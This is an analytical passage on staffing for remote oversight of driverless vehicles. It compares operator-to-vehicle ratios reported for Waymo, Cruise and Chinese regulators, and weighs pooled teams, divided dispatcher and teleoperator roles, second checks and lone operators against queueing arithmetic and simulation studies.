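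Waymo's ratio of remote assistants to cars rules out the idea that people are driving the cars by remote control, but the ratio alone cannot show how often the cars ask for help. Seventy assistants who need 30 seconds per request could answer 8,400 requests an hour, at least five for every moving car. The ratio therefore does not support the claim, in an article quoted by the Cato Institute's website Human Progress, that Waymo's numbers show its cars handle most situations without asking for help.

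Waymo's figure conflicts with one from the Warwick researchers. Future Transport News reported from the researchers' 2025 tutorial that Waymo was "currently believed to maintain a one-to-one ratio" between operators and cars. The article does not say who believed this or how they counted.

Waymo's figure is much more credible. A 1:1 ratio would have required about 3,000 assistants on duty in February 2026. Counting off-duty assistants as well does not explain the difference, because keeping 70 desks staffed around the clock takes roughly 300 people working 40 hours a week, or one for every ten cars. The Warwick figure may have included mechanics, depot workers and other support staff, or it may have been a rumour. Waymo has an interest in making its cars look independent, but it gave its numbers in writing to a senator investigating the subject.

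The same article reports that Cruise had about 1.5 remote operators per vehicle while its service was running. This figure may include other staff, since remote operation would otherwise have needed more people than ordinary taxis do.

Aurora and the five other companies that replied to the senator gave no ratio. May Mobility described its remote staff only as "relatively small" in number. Zoox said it avoids overload by monitoring how busy its staff are and, if necessary, bringing in more people, transferring work to another centre or making fewer robotaxis available. The last measure is the most useful in a surge because it reduces the number of vehicles that could need help, provided the company acts before those vehicles get stuck.

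Older plans often assumed ten vehicles per person. Schwindt and colleagues found this figure in planning assumptions from 2020 and 2021 at Ottopia, which develops remote-operation technology, and Einride, a freight company. Neither assumption shows how many vehicles a person can safely handle.

### Legal limits

Few laws specify how many vehicles one remote operator can look after. Goodall wrote in July 2024 that no jurisdiction required one operator per vehicle. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States, so American companies largely choose their own ratios.

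China is the main exception. According to the article on Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, partly for safety and partly because they feared taxi drivers would lose their jobs. They have since relaxed the rule. This account is second-hand, so the rule's exact wording and scope are uncertain.

A fixed ratio is easy for an inspector to check, but it measures staffing rather than performance. A limit of three vehicles per operator would allow three vehicles that each need 20 minutes of help an hour, which would keep the operator fully occupied. It would forbid 30 vehicles that rarely need help, even though they would leave the same operator with little to do. A limit on how long requests for help may wait would regulate performance more directly. To enforce it, the regulator would need the companies' request data, and it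 would also need a separate rule for emergencies.

An operator's legal duties can also limit the ratio, even if the law sets no number. Switzerland requires operators to monitor driverless vehicles in real time. The more closely an authority expects operators to watch each vehicle, the fewer vehicles one person can look after.

The figures in circulation differ so widely partly because they measure different things:

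| Source of the figure | Operators to vehicles | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 1:43 | Company's count of staff on duty and its whole fleet |
| Future Transport News, on Waymo in 2025 | 1:1 | Unsourced belief |
| Ottopia and Einride | 1:10 | Planning assumption |
| Human Progress, on China | About 1:3 | Former legal requirement, reported second-hand |
| Goodall, 2020 | More than 1:4,000 | Model using test data from 2018 |

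### The case against 30 vehicles per person

Some commercial plans would have one remote operator supervise more than 30 vehicles. The Coventry University review *What is worse than a back seat driver?* criticizes such plans for treating remote operators as easy replacements for safety drivers, although the work is fundamentally different. Remote operators have to deal with delays and unreliable connections, and divide their attention between vehicles. The reviewers see a widening gap between what companies want and what may be appropriate, and want the industry to ask under what conditions it should operate vehicles remotely at all.

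The objection is strongest where one person has to notice problems in 30 particular vehicles and intervene in time. The queueing example also supports it, because when each of the 30 vehicles sends one request an hour, half of the requests have to wait even if the operator never makes a mistake.

It applies less directly to Waymo, even though Waymo's ratio is above 1:30. Requests go to a shared pool, so no assistant supervises 43 cars, and a different assistant may answer the same car's next request.

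The Coventry review does not establish a safe maximum. To find one, an experiment would have to vary the number of vehicles and the rate of requests separately, and count wrong answers as well as slow ones. It would also have to include a surge in requests, such as during a traffic light outage, because a ratio of vehicles to operators that works well under normal demand may fail in a surge.

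## Why remote oversight is usually staffed by a team

A supervision ratio gives the number of operators on duty but not how they share the work. Ten people responsible for 300 vehicles could each take 30, answer requests from one queue, or split into a group that watches and a group that steers. Most researchers who have considered the question favour some kind of team, at least for large fleets. Andersson and Söderman (2024), in *Navigating the Challenges of Remote Operations of Automated Road Vehicles*, call operators' work "frequently a teamwork", although in their experience researchers often study one operator at a time. They drew on research projects and workshops with other specialists and did not compare control centres. The leaders of the Swiss study told Sauvain that large fleets need a clear division between remote operators and dispatchers, rules for escalating difficult cases,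 and spare staff for busy periods.

Razavi's presentation of the Finnish Delphi study's results does not report whether the panel preferred a team to a single operator. It calls for maintenance teams to be available online day and night to fix faults in the systems, the network or the vehicles, but an operator who works alone could also phone such a team. The long list of skills is also consistent with a team, though the panel may have wanted versatile individuals.

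Waymo's fleet, the biggest in America, is far too large for one remote operator. Waymo has roughly 70 remote assistants on duty, about half in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The 70 include its Event Response Team, so fewer than 70 people answer ordinary requests.

Some control stations combine monitoring and driving. Kalamkar, Biener and colleagues (2023), in *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe one at the car-parts maker Valeo that handles four vehicles. It has wall screens for monitoring all four, and a steering wheel and pedals for driving one of them. They write that in German industry, one supervisor already watches several vehicles and takes over one when necessary.

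Keeping even one remote operator on duty around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, so a service needs at least five people on 40-hour contracts. The main disagreement is about how many of them should be on duty at once and whether they should all do the same job.

### Pools, roles and second checks

In a pool, everyone does the same job and whoever is free takes the next request. In a centre with divided roles, one person might watch the fleet while another resolves requests. With a second check, two people look at the same decision before the vehicle acts on it.

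A company can combine these arrangements, as Waymo does with a pool for ordinary requests and a specialised team for crashes. But an argument for one arrangement may not support another. Busy periods, for instance, are a good reason to have a pool but not to have a colleague confirm every answer.

### Sharing the peaks

The queueing arithmetic shows that a pool of operators copes better with chance peaks than operators who each have their own vehicles. This is the strongest argument for having several people on duty. An event like the San Francisco power cut can still leave a pool with a backlog.

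Dividing operators into specialist groups loses part of the advantage of pooling them. In the earlier example, ten operators shared 300 vehicles and 3.6% of requests had to wait. If the company splits them into two groups of five, each trained to handle half of the requests, 13% have to wait, and the average wait rises from 0.4 seconds to about three seconds.

Specialists may work faster. If practice cut their handling time from 60 seconds to 48, about 6% of requests would have to wait, still more than in the single pool. But the average vehicle would be on its way sooner, because the 12 seconds saved on each request far outweigh the extra waiting. Specialisation is therefore worthwhile if it makes people noticeably quicker or more accurate, but nobody seems to have measured whether it does so for remote operators.

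Grabbe and colleagues suggest two ways to keep some flexibility. A standby operator could help whichever group is overloaded, and operators could oversee changing sets of vehicles instead of always the same ten. Both add little cost in a large centre, but in a small one a standby operator might double the number of people on shift.

### Watching and intervening at the same time

An operator who is steering one vehicle cannot give full attention to the others. To measure how much monitoring worsens, Kalamkar and colleagues built a copy of the Valeo control station, connected it to simulated vehicles and recruited 16 licensed drivers with an average age of 25.

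Participants watched for three kinds of alert, saying "map" for heavy traffic on a vehicle's route, "battery" for a nearly empty battery and "camera" for a frozen camera picture. Each 15-minute trial had 18 of these alerts and 18 harmless ones to ignore, such as a traffic jam on a street the vehicle would not use. In some trials participants only monitored, while in others they also drove a simulated car along a marked course with obstacles and decided for themselves how to balance the two tasks.

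Participants missed 25% of the important alerts when they only monitored and 51.7% when they also drove, so the share of missed alerts roughly doubled. Grabbe and colleagues cite this difference of 26.7 percentage points as a "27 % increase" in missed tasks, which understates the effect if read as a relative increase, from 25% to about 32%.

When participants noticed an alert while driving, they responded in 3.46 seconds on average, compared with 3.27 before, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper's introduction mentions reaction times a quarter longer, but the results do not support this. Driving evidently made people miss alerts more than it slowed their response to the ones they noticed. One participant reported looking for alerts only at red traffic lights.

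Kalamkar and colleagues advise against giving one operator both tasks at once. The advice is sound for an operator who drives for long stretches and must notice brief signals, but the experiment made the combination unusually hard. Each alert disappeared after five seconds, whereas a real control centre could leave a low-battery warning on the screen until somebody dealt with it. The researchers acknowledge that software might detect such events. Participants also had no more than five minutes' training before the first trial, and they drove for the whole 15 minutes, while a real operator might only steer around a parked van.

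Remote assistance may interfere less with monitoring than remote driving, because an assistant can briefly look away from a stationary vehicle. The experiment did not test this, and its findings are less relevant to centres like Waymo's, where assistants have no other vehicles to watch while they answer a request.

Wolf and colleagues cite a broader version of the argument, that supporting a vehicle and overseeing a fleet each require the operator to build a mental picture of a different situation. An operator who has spent two minutes studying a junction does not know what the other vehicles did in the meantime. This is a good reason to have someone else on duty, but it does not by itself require permanent roles, because that person could be a second all-rounder who watches the fleet until the first has finished.

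### Different skills and different desks

Specialised roles make more sense if the tasks call for different people, and Schwindt and colleagues think dispatching and teleoperation do. They would also give the two roles different equipment. A dispatcher needs a large monitor, a keyboard, a mouse and good communication systems. A teleoperator needs several screens that give a broad view around the vehicle and, for remote driving, a steering wheel and pedals or a joystick.

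Splitting the work between separate desks saves money, because a centre with 20 staff on duty may need only three driving stations, and only the people who use them need to keep up their driving skills. The company can also match people to the work. For instance, someone who is good with passengers but slow at reading traffic scenes can work as a dispatcher.

However, the researchers did not test whether one person could learn both roles, and participants in the Scania simulator study switched between tasks without much difficulty. Doing both tasks at once may be harder than alternating between them. If so, a company could train everyone for both roles and still have each person do only one at a time.

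### Relief for tired operators

People who watch a screen for hours need breaks, and somebody has to cover for them. SAFER's *Final Report* on its REMOSAFE project notes that an operator's state can impair critical decisions when the work is passive monitoring with occasional interventions. In Kalamkar's experiment, five of the 16 participants said they felt bored or underwhelmed when they only had to monitor, although each trial lasted just 15 minutes.

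Covering breaks costs less per operator in a larger team. May Mobility's operators get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, so one extra person can cover for seven colleagues in turn. A centre with a single desk also needs an extra person, who would be idle for most of the shift unless they had other work. A company could instead stop its vehicles during breaks, which might be acceptable on a factory site at lunchtime but not on a bus route.

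Large companies can spread the work across time zones too. The Philippines is 13 hours ahead of Michigan in winter, so staff there can cover the American night during their own day.

SAFER considered monitoring remote operators with technology that already detects distraction and fatigue in drivers. Such a system could warn a lone operator who is nodding off, but it cannot take over their work. It would be more useful in a team, where a supervisor could send the tired operator on a break.

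The need for relief does not justify dividing roles. If anything, it counts against making one person a full-time monitor, because that person gets the dullest work. A dispatcher and a teleoperator could swap roles every hour, but then both would need both sets of skills, and the company would lose some of the benefit of specialising.

### Several conversations at once

One incident can involve more people than one operator can talk to. Wolf and colleagues list passengers, other road users, the police, the emergency services, field staff and other control centres. They suggest that the fleet manager (their name for the dispatcher) handle general enquiries and pass driving questions to the remote operator. A separate customer support team could also answer passengers' questions.

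Suppose a passenger collapses in a driverless shuttle on a busy road. Someone has to keep talking to the other passengers, call an ambulance and explain where the shuttle is. Someone may also have to move the shuttle to a place where the ambulance can stop. In Wolf and colleagues' framework, the fleet manager answers the emergency call, contacts the ambulance service, switches on the hazard lights and arranges a replacement vehicle. The remote operator connects to the shuttle if it needs to move. Both should be able to open the shuttle's doors in an evacuation.

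One person could do all this one task at a time, but the passengers would wait while the operator set waypoints, and the shuttle would wait during the phone calls. Talking while working on a request would probably slow the operator down, as the digit task did in the German Aerospace Center's test.

When a dispatcher handles the conversations and a teleoperator makes the driving decisions, the dispatcher may learn something the teleoperator needs to know. If a bystander tells the dispatcher that a child has crawled under the shuttle, the dispatcher has to tell the teleoperator before the teleoperator releases the shuttle. Wolf and colleagues recommend that remote operators remain able to talk directly to people in and around the vehicle. This makes lost messages less likely, but it brings back some of the extra work that dividing the roles was meant to remove.

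Urgent calls can go unanswered even when several people are on duty. During the San Francisco power cut, emergency dispatchers calling Waymo spent long periods on hold even though the company had a large team. A company has to reserve staff for urgent calls and keep them on those calls when the ordinary queue grows.

### The dispatcher and the teleoperator

Schwindt and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt describe how a dispatcher and a teleoperator could work together. When a vehicle reaches its limits, the dispatcher forwards the request to a teleoperator and, if necessary, informs passengers, passers-by, the authorities or other vehicles in the fleet.

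After dealing with the request, the teleoperator returns the case to the dispatcher, whether or not the problem is solved. If it is not, the dispatcher looks after the passengers and replaces the vehicle.

The dispatcher therefore hands each case to the teleoperator, who later hands it back. If a shuttle is stuck behind a delivery van, the dispatcher might need to tell the teleoperator that the shuttle has been there for three minutes, that a passenger is standing and that the van's driver has gone into a building. When handing the case back, the teleoperator has to make clear whether the shuttle is driving normally again or still needs a recovery crew. If they misunderstand each other at this point, the shuttle could be left stranded while each believes the other is dealing with it.

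Schwindt and colleagues found that researchers had hardly studied these handovers, because earlier work on control-centre screens did not distinguish the dispatcher from the teleoperator. They leave open when a handover should happen, what information it should include and in what format. For vehicles that often need a simple approval, they suggest letting the dispatcher approve proposed manoeuvres and involve the teleoperator only when a vehicle needs a new path or remote driving.

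This is a sensible compromise, since explaining a simple case can take almost as long as solving it. A ten-second briefing would add 20–30% to the time routine requests took in the German Aerospace Center's simulator. But a dispatcher who approves manoeuvres has to study individual scenes, and meanwhile nobody is watching the fleet. The division of roles therefore protects monitoring less as the dispatcher handles more approvals.

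The Darmstadt division also assumes that dispatchers sit close to their own fleet, while several fleets share the teleoperators. Sharing would enlarge the pool of teleoperators and smooth out peaks in demand from individual fleets. It would also make handovers harder, because a dispatcher and a teleoperator who have never met would have to understand each other within seconds. A company that employs both dispatchers and teleoperators could seat them side by side.

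Wolf and colleagues divide the roles in much the same way but allow for overlap. A fleet manager who takes over operating a vehicle becomes its remote operator, and in a small fleet one person could hold both roles. They also consider letting the fleet manager order a vehicle to stop, since this takes little time, but are unsure whether someone who has been watching the whole fleet would know enough about that vehicle's surroundings to do so.

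### A simulation of divided roles

Grabbe and colleagues simulated automated shuttles on a 20-kilometre urban route to find out when dividing the roles keeps an operator's workload manageable. The journey takes an hour if no shuttle needs help. They varied the number of shuttles per operator (one, five or ten), the rate of requests (low, medium or high), and whether the operator also monitored the fleet or a dispatcher did.

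This gives 18 combinations. Before the runs, they excluded the two with ten shuttles and a high request rate, because the operator would have had to intervene every minute. They ran each of the other 16 a thousand times.

Workload in the model is a number between 0% and 100%. It starts at 50%, rises by five points when the operator assists a vehicle and by 15 when they drive one, and falls during minutes without an intervention. The researchers counted a combination as manageable if average workload stayed between 30% and 70% for the whole hour. They assumed that operators are bored below that range and overloaded above it, and that interventions take longer in both cases.

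Only three combinations stayed within the range:

| Shuttles per operator | Request rate | Roles | Requests for assistance per hour | Requests for remote driving per hour | Fall in workload per quiet minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Low | One person does both | 10 | 2.5 | 2 points |
| 5 | Medium | Divided | 20 | 5 | 4 points |
| 10 | Low | Divided | 20 | 5 | 4 points |

In a simulation by Grabbe and colleagues, an operator could apparently handle twice as many requests when roles were divided. This result follows mostly from their assumption that an operator without monitoring duties recovers twice as fast, by four points a minute instead of two, while each request adds the same workload either way. The simulation is therefore not independent evidence that dividing roles reduces workload. If the true recovery rate were three points a minute, or if handovers added stress of their own,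 the divided team would presumably manage fewer requests.

The request rates are also uncertain. The researchers say they had no data from real services, and the rates come from interviews with seven people, five from universities and two from industry, who knew teleoperation mainly as system designers. At the low rate, each shuttle needs help about three times an hour, including times when the person monitoring steps in before the vehicle requests help.

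The manageable combinations also looked worse after the first hour. By the time the last shuttle arrived, the model's scores for punctuality, passenger satisfaction and safety had all fallen into the critical range because shuttles had to queue for help. In the two cases with divided roles, 20 requests for assistance and five for remote driving take at least 55 minutes of every hour, based on the model's shortest handling times, which include the minute each shuttle needs to stop. Passengers can be left waiting in a queue of stopped shuttles even when an operator's average workload is comfortable.

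The model leaves out several factors that affect the choice between a team and one person. Its operators make no mistakes and nobody talks to passengers, which removes two of the main reasons for having a colleague. Each operator also keeps a fixed group of shuttles, so there is no shared pool. The model also omits misunderstandings between dispatcher and operator, which would count against a team.

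The simulation shows that the workloads that cause boredom and overload can be close together. Five shuttles suited one person at a low request rate but overloaded that person at a medium rate. A company whose request rate changes with the weather or the time of day would therefore need to change its staffing during the day, whichever roles it uses. Grabbe and colleagues recommend such temporary changes in the supervision ratio.

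### A second pair of eyes

A team can divide the work without its members checking each other's decisions. In the Darmstadt workflow, the teleoperator alone decides whether to let the shuttle cross a solid line, and the dispatcher may learn only the result.

A second check could catch a remote operator's errors. In Austin, for example, a Waymo passed a school bus after an operator wrongly answered "No". A colleague who had to confirm the answer might have caught the mistake.

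Suppose two assistants answer the same yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both would be wrong on 0.01% of questions. They would disagree on about 2%, and the vehicle would have to wait while a third person decided. If each were wrong 30% of the time, the upper end of the range that Grabbe and colleagues use, both would be wrong on 9% of questions and they would disagree on 42%.

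Two remote assistants who check the same pictures rarely make independent mistakes. For example, glare on a camera can hide a school bus's flashing lights from both of them. If one assistant is wrong 1% of the time, and half of those errors come from pictures that would mislead anybody, a second check cuts the error rate only to about 0.5%. The second person may also become careless if the first is nearly always right. Hiding the first answer until the second person has given theirs would reduce this carelessness, but it wouldn't prevent errors caused by misleading pictures.

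Reviewing every request a second time would take a lot of operator time. In the earlier pool, ten operators have 300 minutes of work an hour and 600 minutes available. A second review of every request would use all 600 minutes, and the queue would grow without limit. Reviewing one request in ten would add only 30 minutes.

A company could therefore reserve second checks for questions where a wrong answer could injure someone and the vehicle is stopped somewhere safe. The school bus is a good example, because waiting a few more seconds behind its stop arm would have done no harm. For a shuttle stuck on a level crossing, waiting for a second opinion could be more dangerous than accepting a slightly higher chance of error.

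### The case for one person

An operator working alone sees the vehicle stop, speaks to the passenger and chooses the path, so there is no handover in which a colleague could be misinformed. It is also clear whom to ask when something goes wrong.

Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, apply methods from nuclear, oil and gas, and maritime control rooms to remote operation. They cite research that identifies poor communication and coordination among team members as primary causes of accidents and unsafe behaviour, ahead of a lack of technical knowledge. Handovers between dispatcher and teleoperator are therefore a safety concern.

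The finding does not show that people would do better alone, because where crews run the control rooms, nearly all the accidents investigators study involve crews, and many of the mistakes that colleagues caught in time never became accidents. Correa-Jullian and colleagues argue that a team brings more resources for solving problems and adds layers of safety. They stress that everyone must know their role and who has the final say, particularly in an emergency. They also count the vehicle as a member of the team, since it shares the task with the operator. On that view, even a lone operator has to coordinate with the vehicle and can misunderstand it.

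Legal responsibility is another argument for assigning oversight to one person. Germany requires the Technical Supervisor to be a natural person, and Switzerland treats whoever steers a vehicle remotely as its driver. If three people contribute to a decision, a court may find it hard to decide which of them was responsible. For example, a dispatcher might have noticed a cyclist and assumed that the teleoperator had too.

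But neither rule requires that person to work alone. German law lets the supervisor delegate tasks to helpers, and a Swiss operator counts as the driver only while they have control. A team can satisfy both rules by assigning each vehicle to one named person at a time and recording when that changes. The software could require the new operator to accept the vehicle before the previous one can release it. This would also prevent a stranded shuttle from being left with no one responsible for it.

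One objection to dividing the roles is boredom, which comes from the simulation that otherwise supports it. With one shuttle per operator, there was too little work to divide. Workload fell below the manageable range at every request rate, and dividing the roles lowered it further. In the model, the workload of an operator who gets no requests drops from 50% to 30% in ten minutes if they are also monitoring, and in five if they are not.

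This depends on the same assumed recovery rates as the model's case for dividing roles at higher ratios, so it is no better supported. It is still plausible, and it matters little in practice because paying two people to look after one vehicle would cost a company more than paying a driver. Grabbe and colleagues suggest giving underused operators other tasks. A lone operator could, for example, write incident reports between requests, provided the software reliably interrupts them when a vehicle needs help.

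Cost is a stronger argument for a single operator in a small service. Suppose a rural bus company runs three driverless shuttles, and each needs help once an hour for two minutes. That is six minutes of work an hour, far too little to occupy both a dispatcher and a teleoperator. One person can do both jobs, with a colleague on call for crashes and illness. But while that person is helping one shuttle, nobody is watching the other two. The company can accept this only if the shuttles can detect their own problems and wait safely for an answer. Otherwise it needs a second person on duty, even if there is little for them to do.
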